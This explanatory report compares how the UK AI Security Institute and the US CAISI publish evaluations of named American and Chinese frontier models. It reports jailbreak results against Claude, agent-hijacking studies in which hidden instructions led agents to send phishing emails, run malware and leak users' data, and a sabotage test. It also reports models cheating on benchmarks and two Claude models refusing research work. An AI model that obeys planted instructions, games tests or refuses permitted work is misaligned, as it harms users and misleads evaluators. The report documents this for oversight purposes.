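# How openly government AI institutes report on their own side's models: the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

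## The two institutes, their new names and how they obtain models

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are small government bodies that test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They try to find out whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and how easily a user can get round its developer's safeguards. Both began in November 2023 as "AI Safety Institutes" and dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, under governments that wanted AI to drive economic growth.

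The two institutes' publication records differ considerably. CAISI has published a series of often critical assessments of named Chinese models, but very little under its own name about American models, although it tests those too. UK AISI did not name the models in its earliest results. In late 2024 it named two American models in reports written jointly with its American counterpart, and in 2026 it published a series of named results on its own, most of them on American models. Several things could explain this difference. A tester that needs a company's goodwill to get its models may hesitate to embarrass that company, a problem called access dependence here. A government may have given its institute a clear mandate to examine a rival's models and a much vaguer one to examine its own side's. Secrecy rules or contracts may prevent the institutes from publishing results. Or the models themselves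 may explain it, since anyone can download most of the leading Chinese ones, while the leading American ones stay on their developers' servers.

### Two small bodies without regulatory power

Rishi Sunak's government launched the British institute on 2 November 2023, during its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* listed the United States and Google DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google owns, among the institute's partners. AI Safety Institute was the team's third name, after Foundation Model Taskforce and Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. The Biden administration set up its own institute in the same weeks.

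The UK institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), made the case for the new body in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). DSIT argued that most testing of advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, where outsiders could not verify the results. Government would therefore supply "publicly accountable evaluations", free of commercial pressure. The institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. DSIT was vaguer about publication. It said the institute would "appropriately share its findings" with policymakers, regulators, companies, foreign partners and the public. The word "appropriately" left officials to decide how much of a result the public would see.

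Three years on, the AI Security Institute says it has £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of publicly funded computing. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) said the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers. In October 2026 the government promised the institute a further £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

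The institute has belonged to DSIT for most of its life, but its place in Whitehall is now less clear. DSIT's name is missing from two announcements of 12 October 2026. The institute shared the byline of the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) with the National Cyber Security Centre and a culture and digital department. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), spoke for the Cabinet Office and an apparently new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Ministers appear to have reorganised DSIT.

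CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Commerce Department, and has used the name CAISSI since autumn 2026. It reports directly to NIST's director and has offices in Washington and San Francisco, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Its six teams cover agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. None was hiring at the end of September 2026. The careers page gives no headcount, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a small office with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

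CAISI also has much less money than the UK institute. For fiscal 2026 Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI, including "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. Members of the House, asking for more in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), treated the $10 million as an allocation, but "up to" makes it a ceiling. Britain spends about eight times as much on its institute. An office with so small a budget has to choose what to write up, so money alone could explain a short list of publications, but not which countries' models are on it.

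No company has to submit a model to either body. NIST says developers partner with CAISI "on a voluntary basis", and the British institute relies on its own agreements. CAISI still had no basis in statute in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put it into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Because no statute defined its purpose, a commerce secretary was able to change its name and task with a press statement in 2025.

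### London drops bias and keeps the rest

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British renaming, the first of the two, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new AI Security Institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and closer ties to the defence laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

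Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the focus had been on security from the start. That is only partly right. In 2023 DSIT named four priorities for testing: capabilities that malicious people could misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control over AI systems. Effects on society explicitly included biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy. Ten days after Munich, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, saying that other DSIT programmes would handle bias.

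The other three priorities remained. In the same letter Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Some of the work on society also continues, since the AI Security Institute still lists human influence and societal resilience among its research areas. The new name changed little about how the institute tests models for dangerous capabilities.

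In the letter, Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". His written statement to Parliament that day, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), praised American companies for having "led the way in taking security risks seriously" and asked for scrutiny of all models, whatever their country of origin. The praise is a little awkward in a text that announces the testing of those companies, but the rule itself is even-handed. Kyle added that Britain would share the research with its allies, but he gave no instruction to publish or withhold results.

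On the day of the Munich speech, the UK government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, on using AI in public services and science. The department's Sovereign AI unit, a separate team from the institute, had negotiated the agreement and hoped to make more with leading AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a statement that Claude might help British agencies and that Anthropic would keep working with the institute on evaluations. The department was therefore seeking a partnership with Anthropic while its institute examined the company's products, though this does not prove that anyone softened a test result.

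### Washington adds a duty to defend American technology

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. He gave openly political reasons in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed under the guise of national security, and said innovators would no longer be limited by them. CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, two aims that are in some tension for an organisation that tests models.

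CAISI stayed in NIST, and much of its technical work continued. Its duties still included signing voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Two people familiar with its role told Transformer in 2026 that it was continuing the testing and research it had done since the Biden years.

Beyond these core duties, Lutnick made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing. CAISI was also to study the state of international competition and how widely people adopt foreign AI systems. It was to represent American interests abroad, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to secure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. Kyle's announcement, letter and statement contain nothing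 comparable.

This last duty gives CAISI the job of holding off stricter foreign rules for American models. If CAISI found that an American model's safeguards fail under modest pressure, a report naming the model would be useful evidence for a regulator in Brussels or London who wants such rules. The statement does not forbid the report, but it gives the people who would have to approve it a reason to hesitate, even if every developer were happy to cooperate.

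Lutnick's list also divides the testing unevenly. It has CAISI evaluate the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", but look for security vulnerabilities, hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence" only in adversaries' systems. The statement opens with the broader aim of finding vulnerabilities in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", so CAISI has general permission to look for faults in American models and a specific assignment to look for them in Chinese ones. A small office will tend to prioritise the specific assignment.

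### A publication clause for Chinese models only

Seven weeks later, on 23 July 2025, the White House made one of these preferences explicit in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a long list of tasks for federal agencies. In its chapter on free speech and American values, the plan assigns CAISI to study China's frontier models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of how far they follow Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship.

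The plan has no matching clause for American models. The nearest equivalent, near the end, is that CAISI is to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The plan gives the good reason that, because America leads in AI, the dangers in its own models are probably a preview of what its adversaries will soon have. So the White House saw American models as a source of risk, but the plan does not require anyone to publish what the evaluations find.

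The words "as appropriate" leave CAISI free to publish nothing, and the clause covers only political slant and censorship. The plan's separate task on backdoors and other vulnerabilities in adversaries' systems does not mention publication, so CAISI goes beyond what the clause requires when it reports that a Chinese model is insecure or weak at hacking. The plan also does not prohibit reports on American models. Still, it shows that officials had Chinese models in mind when they thought about publishing results on particular models. They dealt with political slant in American models through purchasing rules, under which agencies would buy only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias".

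The two governments had by then moved in opposite directions on whether their institutes should study bias in models. In February Kyle removed bias and freedom of speech from the British institute's work. In July the White House plan told CAISI to study the political leanings of Chinese models. A comparison of the two bodies has to allow for this, because part of what CAISI publishes on Chinese models is in a field where UK AISI no longer does much work on any country's models. NIST wrote in September 2026 that the plan's seventeen tasks for CAISI "remain relevant".

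### How a tester gets hold of a model

A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training produces. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online, where anyone can download, run and modify the model without asking. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model through its own service, on its terms.

There are three ordinary kinds of access to a closed model. The simplest is the public service, which a government tester can use like any paying customer. This is good enough for trying to break a model's protections, because the public version has the same ones. It is less good for measuring what the model can do, because when the model doesn't write an attack program, the tester may be unable to tell whether it refused or lacked the skill. Attempts to extract weapons advice also usually break the developer's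 rules, and the developer can close the tester's account for that.

A second kind of access removes that ambiguity. The developer supplies a version without safeguards, which does not refuse requests and has no filters screening its answers. Results from this version come closer to the model's full ability, which is what matters if criminals later find a way past the safeguards. Only the developer can provide such a version, or the early versions that testers receive before public release for what the institutes call pre-deployment tests. These tests allow the developer to fix faults before customers encounter them, but the model may change before launch, in which case the results describe a slightly different model from the one released. Early versions can come with or without safeguards.

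Testers need hardly any of this for open-weight models. Once the weights are public, they can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot watch, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. They can repeat the test a year later, and so can a university or a rival government that doubts the result. They need the developer's goodwill only if they want the model before release.

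This is why the effects of access dependence and nationality are hard to separate. CAISI could be blunt about a Chinese open-weight model because the model is Chinese, or because nobody in China can withdraw access to it. American open-weight models can help distinguish the two explanations, because CAISI needs no permission to test them, so silence about one would point to something other than access. Closed American models offer a weaker check, because after launch anyone with an account can run tests that do not require the safeguards to be off.

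### What "domestic" means in each capital

CAISI can easily recognise a domestic model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American companies, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has the job of promoting American industry. The foreign models that interest CAISI most come from a country it treats as an adversary under its mandate.

Britain has almost no frontier models of its own. Google DeepMind comes closest, since it is based in London, but its parent company is American. Nearly every leading model that UK AISI tests therefore comes from an ally. Unlike American officials, British ministers have no national champion to protect, and a harsh report on an OpenAI model would not hurt a British exporter. But they do want things from these companies. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced a package that included more money for the institute and up to £200 million in credits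 from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory, with Google DeepMind as another partner. In the same announcement, Kanishka Narayan warned that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas".

Each institute has a "side", for different reasons. The US government has a stake in the commercial success of the firms CAISI tests. The UK government depends on the same firms as a customer and a host, and UK AISI depends on them for models. If national pride or trade were the main reason for withholding results, UK AISI should find it easier than CAISI to publish on American models. If the main reason were the need for access, UK AISI should find it at least as hard, because Britain has less to offer in return and little leverage if a developer stops cooperating.

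### Five questions for every case

To compare cases that differ in so many ways, it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. Whose model was it? The developer's country matters, and so does that country's relationship to the tester's government.

2. Was the model open-weight or closed? If it was closed, the kind of access matters too, since an ordinary account leaves a tester far less beholden than an early version does.

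3. Did the testers report a capability finding or a safeguard finding? A capability finding concerns what the model can do, such as how many hacking tasks it completes. A safeguard finding concerns how well its protections hold up. Developers do not feel the two in the same way. A high hacking score is a warning, but it also advertises a powerful product, whereas nobody buys a model because testers got past its protections in an afternoon. British testers have plenty of safeguard findings: in May 2026 The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that they had found major gaps in every leading model they tested, including Claude and Google's Gemini.

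4. Did the institute name the model? A named report is a publication by the institute itself that identifies the model it tested and gives results. Anonymous results and averages over several models fall short of that. So does a result for a reference model, one that appears only as a yardstick for the model under assessment. An American model can show up by name in a CAISI report in this role without CAISI having assessed it in its own right.

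5. Who published the finding, and when? A developer that announces a government's test of its own model chooses which results to quote and can wait until it has fixed the fault. The date matters because a result that comes out before or at launch can still influence who uses the model and how, while one that appears months later may concern a model that customers have already replaced.

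## The 2024 joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI o1

The institutes published the first of their two joint reports on American models on 19 November 2024, before either institute was renamed. It covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The second, published on 18 December, covered OpenAI's o1. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the institutes had never before shared results from parallel testing of a model ahead of its release.

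Both developers gave the institutes early access. US AISI received its access under agreements it had signed with them in August 2024. Each institute ran its own tests, and the reports show which institute produced which results. The report on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covered the same areas except safeguards.

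### What the models could do

Most of the tests treated the model as an agent. The testers gave it a task and software tools on an isolated computer, ran each command it proposed, showed it the result, and repeated this until it succeeded or ran out of turns.

The hacking tasks were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to get into a system and find a hidden string of text. US AISI used 40 tasks from public competitions. UK AISI used 47, 32 of them private, and graded them by the skill a person would need. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security, while an "apprentice" has one to three years of experience in the field. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

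In the software tests, US AISI asked the models to improve small machine-learning systems and scored the results from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (equal to the best human result). UK AISI set tasks such as repairing a broken server or answering questions from the web.

The reference models were all American: the earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and, in the December report, the upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

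| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, public challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning systems (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
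| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a little better than the older models on most tests. The results for o1 were mixed. It clearly led only on the American hacking challenges, where it solved every challenge that any other model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. US AISI's web summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, described o1 as largely "on par with the reference models" apart from those three.

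Many of these gaps are too small to mean much. The apprentice level had only 13 or 14 tasks, so a single task moves the score by seven or eight points. The upgraded Claude scored 36% at that level in November and 46% in December. The o1 report is also inconsistent on this test. Its summary of the hacking results lists o1's score as 46%, but the detailed results and the web summary list it as 36%, which looks like a hurried mistake.

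In biology, US AISI used a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, such as troubleshooting a protocol or planning how to clone a gene. Claude was clearly weaker than human experts on three of the five question types, level with them on reading tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools. o1 was below the experts on four types and level on tables, though it matched them on cloning when the testers used its most common answer across twenty attempts. For the o1 tests, US AISI also rewrote some questions to remove the list of options, and most scores fell. These tests did not measure knowledge of biological weapons, as the institutes acknowledged in the Claude report.

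### The limits the institutes stated

Both reports open with a disclaimer that nobody should take the results as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes called their findings preliminary. They had worked for only a short time, and they expected ordinary users to find ways to get more out of the models. They had also spent much less on each task than a human expert would cost, so the results may understate what the models could do.

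The institutes were just as cautious about rankings. For the Claude report, they had tuned their agents to work well with Claude, which could put the OpenAI models at a disadvantage. The early version of o1 often made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output. The testers found workarounds but wrote that a version better suited to tools might score higher, so the o1 figures are best read as a minimum.

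### The finding on Claude's safeguards

The most critical part of either report concerns Claude's safeguards. Both institutes sent the model harmful requests, first directly and then with "jailbreaks", inputs designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

Without a jailbreak, 98% of Claude's answers to US AISI's harmful requests received the lowest score for helpfulness. With any of the four jailbreaks US AISI tried, at least half of the answers scored four or five out of five. UK AISI reused an attack it had built for the previous Claude, without adapting it. The new model complied with 78% of the harmful requests in a public test set on the first try and with 98% within five tries. The attack barely affected its accuracy on difficult science questions, so an attacker would have had access to nearly all of the model's capabilities. When Claude worked as an agent, a simple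 attack raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 13% to 84%.

UK AISI concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious requests. It also reported that one published attack succeeded much less often against the new Claude than the old one.

This is a harsh result for a company that markets itself as focused on safety, but the institutes presented it gently. Both added that it was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems, which was probably true. But the only other model whose safeguards they tested was the previous Claude, so readers could not tell whether Anthropic was doing better or worse than its competitors. The institutes made no recommendations and did not report whether Anthropic had fixed anything.

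The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, was less restrained in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, which found "significant shortcomings" in both biology and safeguards. The safeguard results support that conclusion, but the biology results support it much less because Claude did worse than the experts on most of the questions.

The December report on OpenAI's o1 has no section on safeguards. The institutes did not explain why, but they noted that the early version they had lacked some of the protections planned for the public one. Testing unfinished safeguards would have given customers little useful information. The institutes could have tested the public version after launch, and in the Claude report they had announced plans for "more extensive post-deployment evaluations" of this sort.

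### What the developers saw and what the public got

Anthropic and OpenAI received the initial findings before releasing their models. The institutes have not disclosed whether the companies also read the draft reports or could ask for changes.

Both reports came out after the models' release, so the first customers had to choose without the findings. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude on 22 October, four weeks before the report on it, and OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, thirteen days before the o1 report. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety document published with the model on launch day, mentioned the American and British tests but said they were "not included in this report".

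UK AISI withheld its biology results from both reports, saying only that it was not publishing them "at this time". The most likely reason is a fear of helping weapon makers, but that is a guess. Understandably, both institutes also did not name the jailbreaks.

US AISI had less to keep secret because all its tests were based on public question sets. Anyone with an account could have repeated most of them after launch. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had read through o1's hacking attempts, and US AISI still published its results within two weeks of the release. Secrecy therefore did not generally prevent the institute from publishing a report that named an American model, at least when the tests were public.

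The institutes' heavy reliance on developers for access did not stop them from reporting openly either. US AISI graded the answers in its safeguard tests with a private version of Claude that did not refuse requests, which only Anthropic could supply, and still reported that Anthropic's safeguards had failed.

### The agent hijacking study of January 2025

US AISI published another critical result on the same Claude model on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office. NIST now credits the work, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, to CAISI, the institute's later name.

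In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads while working for a user, such as an email or a file, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. US AISI tested for this with AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich. The institute chose the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was among the best models at resisting the attacks already in AgentDojo.

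The strongest of those existing attacks worked 11% of the time. US AISI and British colleagues then developed new attacks aimed at this model, using one set of tasks to build them and another to test them, and the success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings, which they had not been designed for.

Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% with a single attempt at each to 80% with 25. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files for ransom. US AISI also added tests of whether the agent would run hostile programs, copy large amounts of a user's data or send fraudulent emails, and it frequently got the agent to do each of them.

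The study names the model and gives unflattering figures, but US AISI presented it as a lesson in testing methods. A tester who used only the existing attacks would have reported that Claude resisted nearly nine in ten attempts. Because the model was already on sale, US AISI probably needed no special help from Anthropic. US AISI also published its additions to AgentDojo so that others could run the same kind of test.

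CAISI has not disowned the work. The page was last revised in December 2025, well after the institute's name changed. A month later, a notice in the Federal Register (2026) cited research by CAISI staff as having demonstrated the risks of hijacking.

### After January 2025

Between January 2025 and early 2026, neither institute published anything comparable to the two joint reports about an American model. Their own publication lists are the best evidence for this.

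UK AISI's list, *Updates on AISI's work*, shows no other broad assessment of a named American model between the o1 report and spring 2026. That spring, it lists a report on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first of that year's reports on a single named American model.

UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, from November 2025, is the closest to a middle case. The institute had three Claude models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company and watched for attempts to sabotage safety research. It found none, although two of the models often refused to do the work. The institute warned that its method could miss sabotage by a sophisticated model, which might make an attempt only when confident of success. The report gave results for named models, but it covered only one kind of risk, and its main finding was favorable to Anthropic.

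The gap has lasted longer in the United States. After January 2025 and up to late 2026, every assessment of a specific model in NIST's news list concerns a Chinese model. CAISI also has a separate research blog, where American models might have appeared. A December 2025 post there discusses cheating by models in CAISI's own tests, but CAISI wrote it as a study of a measurement problem, using old test records.

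CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from early 2026, describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models, and succeeded against every model. CAISI wrote that the models "differed sharply" in how often the attacks worked and that such comparisons can help users choose between them. The post names none of the 13, but it repeats an earlier finding that DeepSeek's models are easier to hijack than leading American ones. Several frontier developers were partners in the research, which may partly explain why the 13 models are not named. A year earlier, the same office had published hijacking rates for a named Claude model.

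An earlier test of an open-weight model also predates the gap, so it is not an exception. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading and questions in fourteen languages. US AISI described this as practice in joint testing and did not aim for new findings. The exercise provides almost no evidence of whether the institutes would publish a serious weakness in an American open-weight model.

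The lists show when publication stopped, but not what the institutes tested and did not publish. The gap in American reports began around the change of president, more than four months before Lutnick gave CAISI its new mandate. The gap in British reports began at the same time, although the British government had not changed. UK AISI may have lost its partner for joint reports because of American politics, but that cannot explain why it did not continue alone.

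A simple explanation based on UK AISI's dependence on developers for access does not fit well either. A year after the institute reported that Claude's safeguards could not stop a determined attacker, Anthropic gave it a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 for the sabotage tests. One blunt report had evidently not ended the relationship, though the institute may still have worried about the effect of a series of them.

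## The September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published its first major report under its new name on 30 September 2025, an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer in Hangzhou. DeepSeek had released its open-weight model R1 in January, and downloads of Chinese models had risen steeply since. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and concluded that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. The report is 69 pages long (Mireles, 2025, *U.S. NIST Report on DeepSeek*), but most of the public debate has been about a few striking numbers in NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, some of which are much better supported than others.

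### Seven models and nineteen benchmarks

CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update of R1) and V3.1, which NIST treated as the best of the three. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It ran 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Thirteen measured performance, and the other six presumably covered security and censorship. Some benchmarks were public, and others were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

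*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the models from their weights on its own machines rather than through the developers' services. That can't be true of GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are private, but it makes sense for DeepSeek. The results therefore apply to anyone who downloads a DeepSeek model, including an American company that sends no data to servers in China.

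NIST presented the evaluation as a response to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, but the US government had begun testing Chinese models earlier. Two weeks before the plan came out, Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) described a government memo on such tests. The State and Commerce Departments were asking Chinese models a standard set of questions, in Chinese and English, to see how closely the answers followed Beijing's positions. A State Department official said the government might publish the results to raise awareness of the risks. It is unclear whether CAISI, which is part of Commerce, ran any of those tests.

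### Where DeepSeek trailed and where it didn't

According to NIST, the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks". The scores behind this claim are easiest to see in a table from CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model. CAISI used the same methods as in the DeepSeek report and listed the older models' scores alongside Kimi's.

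| Benchmark (% solved) | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
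| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |

The "20%" is a relative difference and the bottom of a range. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in published software, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%. Opus 4 therefore led by 12 percentage points, or 22% more tasks. On the two hacking benchmarks, the best American model solved over 80% more tasks than V3.1, so the headline number understates DeepSeek's weakness at hacking.

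"The best U.S. model" also changes from row to row. GPT-5 was well ahead on Cybench, while Opus 4 led on SWE-bench and, narrowly, on CVE-Bench. If CAISI had compared DeepSeek's models with GPT-5 alone, the U.S. lead in software would have shrunk to 15%. The overall result would have been the same, because GPT-5 beat all three DeepSeek models on all eight benchmarks.

V3.1 beat the other American models on some benchmarks. It scored higher than Opus 4 on both mathematics tests and, by half a point, on science. It beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks and lost on the two hacking ones. On performance alone, a company choosing between these two open-weight models would have had good reason to pick the Chinese one for anything except security work.

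News coverage left out much of this. NIST had claimed only that the best American model was ahead of the best Chinese one. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, wrote that three DeepSeek models fell behind four American ones "across almost every benchmark", and Tom's Hardware wrote that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models outperformed DeepSeek across 19 benchmarks.

The most technical criticism of the scores came from Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, an issue of a newsletter that follows open-weight models. They found that CAISI's scores for DeepSeek on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and a third knowledge test were close to those DeepSeek had published itself, but that its score on SWE-bench, which they consider one of the most important benchmarks, was far too low. They blamed a weak "harness", the software that lets a model read files, run commands and try again, and said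 the harness can matter as much as the model itself.

The best reply is that a common harness is a normal way to compare models, and a weak one would have held back GPT-5 and Opus 4 too, though not necessarily by the same amount. The American and British institutes warned of this problem in their 2024 report on Claude, because they had tuned their agents to that model. In its later evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI acknowledged that its SWE-bench scores run lower than other evaluators'. Lambert and Brand are probably right that V3.1 was better at programming than its score suggests, but it is harder to say whether it was any closer to Opus 4.

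A second problem came to light two months later, in CAISI's study of models cheating on its tests. In old records, CAISI found three cases of GPT-5 solving a Cybench challenge by finding the answer on the internet. It found none for R1 or R1-0528. On CVE-Bench, where a model has to attack a server through a particular known flaw, Opus 4 and several other models got credit for causing the required damage another way. CAISI did not say whether these records were the ones behind the DeepSeek report. If they were, the reported American lead in hacking is a little too large, especially on CVE-Bench, where the records covered only 15 tasks and each is worth almost seven percentage points. The lead is unlikely to vanish, since CAISI described successful cheating as relatively rare on most of its benchmarks.

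Internal tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025 also support the direction of the result. The institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking. That finding covers open-weight models in general, so either openness or nationality could explain the gap.

### One cheap American model

NIST headed its cost comparison "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". The evidence concerned one American model, which cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar results across the 13 performance benchmarks. NIST did not name the model in the release, but Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as GPT-5-mini.

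CAISI's basic approach of comparing the cost of whole runs was sensible. Developers charge by the token, a small piece of text, and a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it writes at great length or fails and has to start again. According to Ticong, CAISI's totals included retries and tool calls, which erased much of DeepSeek's advantage in list price.

The choice of prices is easier to criticise. CAISI used what developers charge for access through their own services, according to *The US government labels DeepSeek a national security risk*, a news story reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. But users can also run DeepSeek's model on their own hardware, where the cost depends on their machines and how busy they keep them. They can do the same with gpt-oss, unlike GPT-5-mini, so gpt-oss would have been the natural comparison. NIST's release has no cost figure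 for it, or for GPT-5 or Opus 4.

The figure also went out of date quickly. The same story, citing the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reported that DeepSeek had just released newer models and cut its prices by more than half, with no loss of performance. Suppose a batch of work cost $100 with V3.1 and $65 with GPT-5-mini. After the cut, DeepSeek would charge less than $50 for it, provided the new model used about as many tokens. CAISI can hardly be blamed for leaving out models released in the last few weeks before publication. But by the time Americans read in October that DeepSeek was the more expensive choice, this was probably no longer true. CAISI later found DeepSeek V4 to be cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

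### Hijacked agents and jailbroken models

The safeguard findings concern R1-0528, which CAISI judged the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, and they are much harsher than the capability findings.

CAISI ran the hijacking tests in a simulated environment. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average twelve times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions than agents based on American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details. Ticong gave one pair of underlying rates, for the older R1, which tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

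A ratio such as "twelve times" is a poor measure of the actual danger, because it could describe 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. But no agent can fail more than 100% of the time, so the American average can't have been higher than about 8%, assuming CAISI divided one average rate by the other. That is a low rate, but the institute's own earlier work is a reason for caution about it. In its January 2025 study, attacks written specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked far more often than existing ones. NIST did not mention in its release whether CAISI wrote new attacks for each model in the DeepSeek comparison. If CAISI used the same generic attacks on all of them, the result is good evidence that DeepSeek's models are vulnerable to simple attacks, but much weaker evidence that the American models withstand skilled attackers.

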